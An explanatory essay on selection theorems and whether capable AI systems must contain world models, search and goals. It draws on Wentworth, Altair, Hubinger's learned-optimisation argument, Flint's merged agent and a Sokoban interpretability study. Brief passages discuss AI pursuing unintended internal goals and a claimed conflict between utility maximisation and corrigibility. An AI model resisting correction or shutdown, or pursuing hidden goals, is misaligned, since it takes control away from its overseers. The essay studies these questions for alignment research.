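Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) gives a more detailed version, based on wording by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a solution. In this version, if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability approaches 1 as systems become larger or more strongly optimised.

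Kwa's wording left out "robustly", and Wentworth added it after a comment by Thane Ruthenis. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 20°C in normal weather. Ruthenis had in mind a thermostat that could do so even if a hostile human civilisation were trying to cool the room.

Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. It need not try every action in turn. Almost all the information that passes between this part and the rest of the system has to be in the goal or the plan, so the conclusion includes a claim about modularity. The world model is a second such part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like. Stray effects, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, don't matter if they carry no information.

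Wentworth gives no credit for behavioural equivalence. He names the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator Theorem as results that would score zero. He would also reject a proof that, like the theorem by Richens and colleagues, assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment.

### A table in place of an agent

The standard counterexample is a lookup table. Suppose an engineer runs a planning robot on every history it could encounter and records each action in a table. A second robot that looks up its history in this table will behave exactly like the first, but it contains no search process and no part that predicts anything.

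With one binary observation per step, there are 2³⁰ histories of length 30, or about a billion. If each action is also binary, a table listing the action for each history takes up about 134 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Each extra step doubles the size, so at 60 steps the table would need about 144,000 terabytes.

The theorems by Richens and colleagues and by Nayebi can't rule out the table, because it has the same policy as the planning robot. They show that a world model or a memory can be recovered, but not that the agent implements it.

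Garrabrant didn't accept the table as a direct counterexample, because making it might require an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. The engineer's table satisfies this version, since a planning robot produced its contents. A commenter raised a similar case, the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Any search for that routine happened over generations of ancestral wasps.

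The longer version is more plausible but less useful for predicting what a particular device will do next. After the last step in the table, the second robot has no entry to look up, while the planning robot can keep planning. An engineer who had tested both for 30 steps would need to know how each works inside to predict this difference.

### Altair's partial formalisation

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, set out part of a formal version in 2024. A policy has an internal state m and the environment has a state s. At each step, the environment produces an observation, the policy updates its state and acts, and the environment changes in response:

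m′ = update(m, observe(s))

s′ = respond(s, act(m′)).

Altair then imagines running every policy in some class in every environment in another class. Each policy gets a score for its performance across all the environments up to time t. A filter keeps only the policies whose score is within δ of the ideal and whose description is at most n bits long. The hope is that every policy π that passes the filter satisfies

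struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where *struct* measures agent structure from 0, perhaps for a lookup table, to 1 for an ideal agent. Ideally, ε would approach zero as the test gets longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. Someone who knew a network's size, its performance and how long it had run could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table that stores a one-bit action for every history up to length t needs 2^(t+1) − 2 bits. If the limit n is a million bits, such a table can cover 18 steps, which take 524,286 bits, but not 19, which take 1,048,574. But n must also be large enough to allow at least one genuine agent.

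Altair doesn't specify the class of environments, how to combine scores from different environments, or how to describe policies so that their structure is visible. Most importantly, he doesn't define *struct*. He acknowledges that the result isn't yet a conjecture, because he has given only type signatures for most of its objects.

The choice of environments could determine whether the claim is true. Altair gives the example of a class containing only mazes without loops. A policy that follows the left-hand wall solves all of them with a very short program. It would pass any reasonable filter, yet it has no map and compares no routes. Excluding tables therefore isn't enough, because simple rules can also do well.

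### Later results from Dovetail

Two later results from Altair's group rule out lookup tables more precisely. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculates the minimum size of an optimally compressed table that stores each input alongside its output. If all m entries are different, the table needs at least m log₂ m bits.

Suppose a program of a million bits appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives. A lookup table of a million bits can hold at most about 63,000 entries, enough for about 31,500 inputs and their outputs. If the program gives the right answer for more inputs than that, it can't be a lookup table. Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem.

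A commenter objected that a program could first reduce its input to a remainder, such as the last digit of a number, and then look that up in a small table. Harwood replied that such a program isn't just a table, since the first step captures something about the function. The bound therefore shows that the program contains some shortcut, but not what kind.

Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* derives a definite structural feature. Cross models a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads its history and goal one symbol at a time, and the state it ends in determines its action. Cross tests policies on increasingly large sets of goals and asks how fast the expected number of successes grows.

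A finite table eventually runs out of entries and takes a default action on every remaining input. From then on, its successes can grow no faster than those of a policy that always takes that action. So a policy whose successes grow faster than those of every constant policy can't be a finite table, and it must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting some states, so the policy must contain at least two separate loops.

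Cross's theorem establishes that there are loops, which are a kind of internal structure, but Cross acknowledges that loops are a long way from agency. Suppose each goal is a list of left and right turns, and the robot's input always ends with the next turn on the list. A robot that always turns left succeeds on only one list of each length, or 10 of the 2,046 lists with up to ten turns. A robot that repeats the last symbol it read succeeds on all of them. This second robot satisfies the theorem with two internal states, no world model and nothing to search.

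Cross also had to assume that every policy is a finite automaton. The theorem by Richens and colleagues needs no such assumption because they treat the policy as a black box. Any proof about a policy's internal structure has to start with some description of what that structure could be.

### Searching in training or at run time

The best-known reason to expect more than loops is the earlier argument about a robot choosing among 1,024 routes through a building. It comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

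Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training can supply a total of P bits of optimisation, and that the environment comes in N varieties. Training can spend x bits on a search procedure, which then supplies f(x) bits of its own in every variety. The remaining bits go into responses to particular varieties. The optimisation available in each variety is then

(P − x)/N + f(x).

As N grows, only the first term shrinks. Suppose training supplies 100 bits, and a search procedure that picks the best of 16 routes uses 60 of them. Checking 16 routes supplies 4 bits.

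| Number of layouts | Bits per layout from memorised routes alone | Bits per layout with the search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 |

With ten layouts, training can pick the best of the 1,024 routes for each layout. With a hundred, it can rule out only half the routes for each, and the search procedure does better. The two designs perform equally well at 15 layouts.

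This explains why variety should favour systems that work out their responses as they run, but it doesn't establish that they do so by searching. Keeping to the left-hand wall also provides useful optimisation in every maze, and training could find that rule with far fewer bits than it would need to find a planner. The argument is stronger for environments where no such rule works, but a theorem would have to define those environments. Hubinger and colleagues also note that search takes time, so a penalty on running time favours fixed responses.

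### Flint's merged agent

Even if a system does model the world and plan, the two activities might not occupy separate parts. Alex Flint argued this in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He described an agent that starts with an arbitrary plan and repeats the following steps:

- sample several possible models of the world;
- score each model by how well it fits the evidence;
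- adjust the plan a little to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models with higher scores.

Suppose a robot has to choose how much force to use on a bolt. The right force is 10 units according to one model and 20 according to another. Based on the evidence, the models have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the penalty for an error is proportional to its square. A conventional agent would turn the scores into probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, store them, and then calculate that the best force is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5.

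Flint's agent only keeps adjusting a force F. If it samples both models each time and uses a step size of 0.5, the update is

F ← F + 0.5 × [0.2 × (10 − F) + 0.6 × (20 − F)].

Starting from zero, F goes to 7, then 11.2, then 13.7, and approaches 17.5. The agent reaches the same plan without storing the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Flint claims that an observer with only the machine code would find it very hard to separate the world model from the planning, and would never find the agent's overall beliefs stored in memory.

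The example undermines Wentworth's conclusion as he worded it, but the program still has a step that generates models and a step that scores them against the evidence. An engineer who located the scoring step could learn a lot about what the agent predicts. Flint suspected that he could entangle the two processes further, but he didn't show how.

Flint's agent also exposes a gap in Altair's filter. Its program is only a few lines long, so a limit on length wouldn't exclude it. But it generally needs more computation, because it samples and scores models again at every step. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most computationally efficient version must separate modelling from planning. Such a theorem would need a limit on running time.

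Flint gave an example in which efficiency does lead to separation. A central computer deploys simple robots each day and makes more copies of whichever ones collected the most of some resource. This system's world model is hard to locate. To speed up the system, an engineer could train a predictor on video from the robots and then search for robot designs that the predictor rates highly. The predictor is now clearly a world model, and the search is planning. But a human engineer chose this arrangement, and Flint doubted that every natural process would arrive at it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* supports his doubt with the example of brains, in which the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback.

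Wentworth answered a separate question from Flint but didn't respond to the merged agent itself. Flint had asked whether a single system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would disprove the claim. Wentworth said that it could in principle, but that it might instead show that the problem statement had left out a condition. He said a disproof should establish that nothing basically like the claim is true.

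Flint then suggested a computer that waits 24 hours, then takes over other machines with an automated attack. Adam Jermyn answered that the attack works only until someone fixes the flaw it exploits, so the computer doesn't steer the world robustly. This is a fair reply to the example, but Wentworth's standard makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can turn each counterexample into a new condition. Wentworth accepts that someone has to judge when the conditions have become too restrictive.

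### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can also look inside a trained system. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

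The network is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit world model and no search procedure. It has three layers of memory, each storing 32 numbers per grid square, and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

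They first checked whether the network represents its future moves. For each square, they trained one probe to read from the network's memory whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction. Another probe read whether a box will leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe was a linear classifier that used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the information they read.

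The decoded plans looked like routes from boxes to targets. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later behaviour.

The researchers edited the plans to test whether they affect behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the player normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits with patterns from untrained probes. They tested edits to the player's route on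 200 levels and edits to a box's route on another 200.

| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for untrained probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but trained probes did better in every column. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every move, so it may have worked partly like a wall across the short route. Even so, the edits changed the rest of the decoded plan as well as the next move.

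This is evidence about how the network works internally, which no theorem about policies can provide. Changing a few numbers in the network's memory redirects a whole sequence of moves, much as overwriting a thermostat's stored set point changes its later behaviour. To make the same change in a lookup table, an engineer would have to rewrite the entry for every history along the new route. The experiment also shows that reward alone can lead a network to plan, at least when each puzzle is different and mistakes are permanent.

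This result comes from one kind of network, whose grid-shaped memory and repeated updates suit the puzzle well, so it doesn't show that good play *requires* planning. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another architecture and another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The structure they found also differs from the one Wentworth described. "A box will leave this square to the left" is both a prediction about the box and a decision about where to push it, and the network stores it as a single item in all three layers. This is closer to Flint's merged agent than to a search process that consults a separate world model. The probes detect planned routes but not the goal those routes serve. An engineer who wanted the same network to keep boxes off the targets could block individual routes, but the experiment doesn't identify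 a goal she could change instead.

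## How exact and robust must such a theorem be to help with alignment?

To change the Sokoban player's goal, an engineer would need to know what form a goal takes inside a network and where to look for it. Wentworth had problems of this kind in mind when he wrote in *Selection Theorems* that good enough theorems would get researchers most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment. In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how. He could imagine a theorem showing that AI systems are aligned by default, but if they aren't, he couldn't see how a theorem would quickly lead to a solution.

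Wentworth named two uses, one of which is learning human values. Nobody can infer people's values from their behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with policies like the pizza diner's. Wentworth thought a selection theorem could justify such assumptions by deriving them from the process that shaped people. It could also indicate how precisely the assumptions hold. For example, if a preference changes the expected number of offspring by one part in 100,000 in a population of 1,000, chance affects its spread far more than selection does, so we shouldn't expect evolution to have tuned it finely.

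The other use is finding goals inside trained systems. A theorem could identify the training conditions under which a network comes to contain an agent with its own goals, and what those goals would be like. Researchers could also use it to work out what to look for in the network's internals. Wentworth thought the main obstacle to ensuring that a network pursues its training objective was the lack of a reliable way to find such goals.

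Shah remained more excited about studying particular ways of developing advanced AI than about studying abstract models of agents. He didn't expect a theorem to predict catastrophe just from the assumption that an agent is intelligent. Coherence arguments, for instance, need an extra premise, such as that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Even so, he expected the programme to be more useful than other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed.

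### Choosing a model to suit its purpose

Charlie Steiner asked what stops him from modelling people differently on different occasions, sometimes with all-or-nothing beliefs and sometimes with probabilities. One user might want a ranking of actions, and another might want a utility function and the world model it applies to. Steiner expected researchers to choose a model's form by what they need it for, such as comparing two models' ratings of the same possible future.

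Wentworth answered that the system may not have the structure that the request assumes. His example was asking for a single best estimate and a margin of error when the probability distribution has two peaks. If a visitor will arrive at either 9:00 or 17:00, with equal probability, the average arrival time is 13:00, when the visitor certainly won't arrive. Similarly, someone could compute a utility function for a person with preferential gaps, but would also have to work out where the approximation fails.

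I think Steiner's next example supports Wentworth's side. A programmer labels some of a model's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", then trains the whole model to predict what a person does. With enough computing power, training may store an accurate simulation of the person in those parameters without respecting the labels. Steiner's remedy was a learning method that balances simplicity and accuracy differently. Our purposes can determine what we ask about a person's values without ensuring that the answers correspond to anything in the person.

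### Premises that someone can check

For both uses, the premises must hold for the process that actually shaped the person or the network, and someone must be able to check that they do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires regret of at most δ on every goal up to a certain depth. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so nobody can test them all. Ten simple goals can be arranged into 1,000 sequences of length three, and a goal can accept any set of these sequences as alternatives, which gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ goals.

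The proof needs only the either-or goals, but testing all of them would make the extraction unnecessary, because an engineer could estimate the transition probabilities directly from the test results. With 50 tries per goal, each transition probability has 51 either-or goals, so testing each goal once would give her 51 × 50 = 2,550 tries for each transition. From these she could estimate a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.006, while the theorem's error bound for the same probability, with δ = 0.1, is about 0.045.

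Extracting the model saves work only if the engineer has easier-to-get evidence that the robot is competent, such as a long record of success at similar goals. Her confidence in the model then depends on how similar those goals are.

### Conclusions that weaken gradually

People are inconsistent and trained networks make mistakes, so a theorem that applies only to perfect agents covers neither. The theorems about many goals also apply to some imperfect agents. This table gives their error bounds for a transition with probability 0.5 and goals with 50 tries.

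| Regret allowed on every goal (δ) | Policy that never randomises | Policy that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | no guarantee |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | no guarantee |

The right-hand column comes from Cifuentes, whose theorem requires δ to be below 0.5.

The result can also hold when premises about the environment are slightly wrong. Nayebi allows for a gap between what follows when an agent chooses an action and what would follow if someone imposed it. Suppose a robot mostly turns bolts on warm days, when they are looser, and nobody records the temperature. A bolt might come loose 90% of the time when the robot chooses to turn it, but only 85% of the time if someone made the robot turn it on random days. The error bound grows by the difference, 0.05.

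### New situations, rare events and growing capability

An AI that acts on human values will face choices that no human has faced, and a network's goal matters most after training ends. An accurate extracted world model is enough in principle to plan for any well-defined objective, including new ones, but it describes one environment with fixed probabilities. The theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changes to the environment, provided the agent already performs well under a large set of them.

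Rare accidents are a separate problem because an imperfect robot's world model can leave them out, as the shearing bolts showed, and measuring error in bits also hides them. Learning whether a 1-in-1,000 accident happens provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average. If the translation theorem for natural latents leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the variable that two agents share could miss the accident entirely.

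A safety guarantee also has to keep holding as the system improves. DragonGod, reviewing *Selection Theorems*, hoped for guarantees that get stronger with optimisation, partly because limits are often easier to analyse than the stages before them. The bounds in the theorems about world models tighten in this way. But people will have to deal with systems that haven't reached the limit, so they also need to know how quickly a property emerges.

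DragonGod also mentions a negative result, that maximising expected utility conflicts with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to a footnote, Jessica Taylor considers this claim a research intuition rather than a theorem. If someone proved it from the coherence theorems, it would apply only to systems that meet the theorems' premises.

### Finding the part

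To inspect or edit an agent's goal, researchers have to know where it is in the network. Extracting a world model from a policy works even if a company keeps the network's internals private, but it doesn't show where in the network that model is. Extraction can also underestimate what an agent knows. A robot with an excellent world model may fail at many goals because it plans badly, and the theorem then guarantees little about what an outsider can extract.

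Researchers can instead alter a suspected part and check whether behaviour changes accordingly, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player. Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of test to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to respond competently to a change in its representation of the world is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This concern doesn't undermine the Sokoban result, since the edits did change the moves. But it makes a failed edit harder to interpret, because the part may be absent or the agent may have responded badly to the change.

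### One failure in a hundred tasks

Suppose we test a factory robot on 100 equally common tasks. It does 99 of them as well as possible. The other task is to close a gas valve after an alarm, which the best policy always manages and the robot never does. The robot's average regret is 1%, but its worst-case regret is 100%.

The worst-case theorem then guarantees nothing, even about the 99 tasks the robot does perfectly, because its bound divides by 1 − δ, which is zero. An average-case theorem still applies, but it doesn't rule out the failure. If we treat the tasks as Nayebi's bets, with a margin of at least 0.25, an average regret of 1% allows the wrong bet on up to 1.5% of draws. The valve task makes up only 1% of draws, so the robot can get it wrong every time.

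An evaluator can partly fix this by testing the valve more often. If a task makes up a share p of the evaluation and the average regret is r, then

regret on that task ≤ r / p.

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.01, the limit is 1, which allows complete failure. If half of the tests were about the valve, the same average regret would limit the failure to 2%, and this robot would fail the evaluation with an average regret of 50%. Adding tests in this way works only for dangers that the evaluator has thought of, and each extra valve test leaves fewer tests for everything else.

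### When one approximation feeds another

An alignment method would probably combine several theorems, using the approximate output of one as the input to the next. Suppose an overseer extracts a world model and uses it to check a 20-step plan. If the model gives each step a 0.95 probability of success, the whole plan should succeed with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. But if each step's probability could be off by 0.03, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.67. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.05 in the plan's probability. However, a world model that overestimates a robot's grip will probably do so at every step, so the errors would accumulate instead.

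Inferring a goal can magnify errors further. Suppose a robot is indifferent between a guaranteed delivery of oil and a gamble that might deliver a new pump. If the extracted chance of getting the pump is 0.1, the robot values the pump ten times as much as the oil. If that chance is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. If the extracted chance is 0.01 and could be off by up to 0.015, the ratio could be 40 or any higher number.

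The theorems on natural latents can also be chained. The improved proof shows that if a stochastic latent has an error of 0.01 bits, there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. The translation theorem's bound includes the redundancy error twice, so it could allow up to 1.92 bits of uncertainty between two agents, plus any error in the other agent's latent. A variable with two equally likely values contains only 1 bit, so the combined guarantee could be worthless for it. If the true factor in the first step is about 2, as experiments suggest, the total is only about 0.04 bits. The constant factors in these bounds can therefore determine whether the result is usable in practice.

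### Scoring the theorems

The next two tables score six results against the requirements above. "Natural latents" refers to the translation theorem for deterministic latents.

| Result | Do its premises fit real training? | Does it weaken gradually? | Does it cover new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | Rarely: trained agents often have internal states that affect their choices | No: they require full consistency | No: they cover only the bets on offer |
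| Gooder Regulator | Partly: weights can act as the memory, but training seldom reaches an optimum | No: it requires optimal decisions | No: the memory has to serve only the tasks in its class |
| Richens and colleagues | Rarely: even the agents in their experiment failed completely at some goals | Yes: the error grows smoothly until δ is close to 1 | Partly: new goals, but the same environment |
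| Cifuentes | Partly: policies can randomise and states can be hidden, but no goal in the set can go badly | Partly: for random policies, the guarantee stops at δ = 0.5 | Partly: new goals, but the same environment |
| Nayebi | Partly: average regret is enough, but training has to reward the right bets | Yes: the bounds grow in proportion to regret | No: they hold for the evaluation's own mix of tests |
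| Natural latents | Unknown: the theorem starts from shared predictions, not from training | Partly: it tolerates errors in the latents, but not disagreement about predictions | No: a change in the world can change which latents are natural |

| Result | Does it cover rare, costly events? | Does it locate the part? | Does it hold as capability grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | No: consistent beliefs can still be wrong about accidents | No: they concern behaviour | Partly: capable agents may waste less, but can keep preferential gaps |
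| Gooder Regulator | Yes, at an exact optimum: every task that can occur counts | Partly: it describes the memory's contents, but someone has to find the memory | Partly: only if the more capable system is still optimal |
| Richens and colleagues | Partly: their bound needs very long goals | No: it uses only the policy | Yes: longer goals and lower regret reduce the error |
| Cifuentes | Partly: rare transitions again need long goals | No: it uses only the policy | Yes: longer goals reduce the error |
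| Nayebi | No: the average can hide them | No: it lists distinctions, not where the agent stores them | Yes, on the same tests: lower regret tightens the bounds |
| Natural latents | No: a rare event contains too few bits | No: the shared variable could be encrypted | Partly: only while both agents make the same predictions |

The theorems that score best are about world models and memory, but Wentworth's two uses mostly concern goals, which those theorems take as an input.

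### Is "agent" the right type?

DragonGod's objection applies to the whole table. The review warns that the first artificial general intelligence might come mostly from self-supervised training, in which a network learns to predict parts of its training data. Theorems about agents would then describe the wrong kind of system. A base language model, which is trained this way on text, can continue a speech for or against a proposal without favouring either side.

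The Kelly criterion suggests how selection could favour accurate probabilities in a model trained to predict the next word, but it gives no reason to expect the model to have a goal. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of p, its training loss is log(1/p). Suppose a bettor spreads all her wealth over the possible next words in proportion to the model's probabilities. Each word then multiplies her wealth by p times the payout on that word, so the probabilities that give the lowest average loss also make her wealth grow fastest.

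By 2026, however, developers usually train a base model further, often with reinforcement learning. People then give the resulting system instructions and let it operate software, as with the language-model agents in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*.

Such a system takes an instruction and a history and returns an action. The theorems about many goals assume no other type, and Richens and colleagues count following instructions among the goals they consider. The objection therefore has little force against those theorems if the system performs well enough and its environment meets their other conditions.

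The objection is stronger against the coherence theorems. DragonGod criticises them for assuming that preferences are complete, never change and don't depend on how the agent reached its present position. A system that follows instructions to argue for a proposal in the morning and against it in the afternoon has no fixed preference about the proposal. A theorist could make the instruction an input to the system's utility function, but that would only describe how the system responds to instructions, not show whether it also has an aim that stays the same when they change.

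### Knowing the type without knowing the goal

Suppose someone proved that training gives a network such an aim, and that the aim is a function of variables in the network's world model. The proof wouldn't identify the function. If the world model had ten yes-or-no variables, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into good and bad. Even if the network's behaviour in training showed how it sorts 100 of those situations, 2⁹²⁴ possible aims would remain.

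Some of the remaining goals would differ in ways that matter. A robot that keeps a pump running might value water flowing or just the motor turning. Both goals lead to the same actions in a factory where water flows whenever the motor turns. They lead to different actions when a pipe bursts, because a robot that values only the motor turning will leave it running. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine an agent's rewards only if it has the agent's optimal policy in several environments. An engineer would therefore have to test the robot with burst pipes as well as intact ones, and would still need to assume that it acts optimally for its goal.

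Knowing the type would make the search easier. Someone who knows that a thermostat stores its set point as a number in a memory cell can find the cell and read it, without watching the switch at every temperature. She still has to read the cell to learn whether the number is 20 or 35, and she can't learn from the thermostat which temperature the people in the room would prefer.
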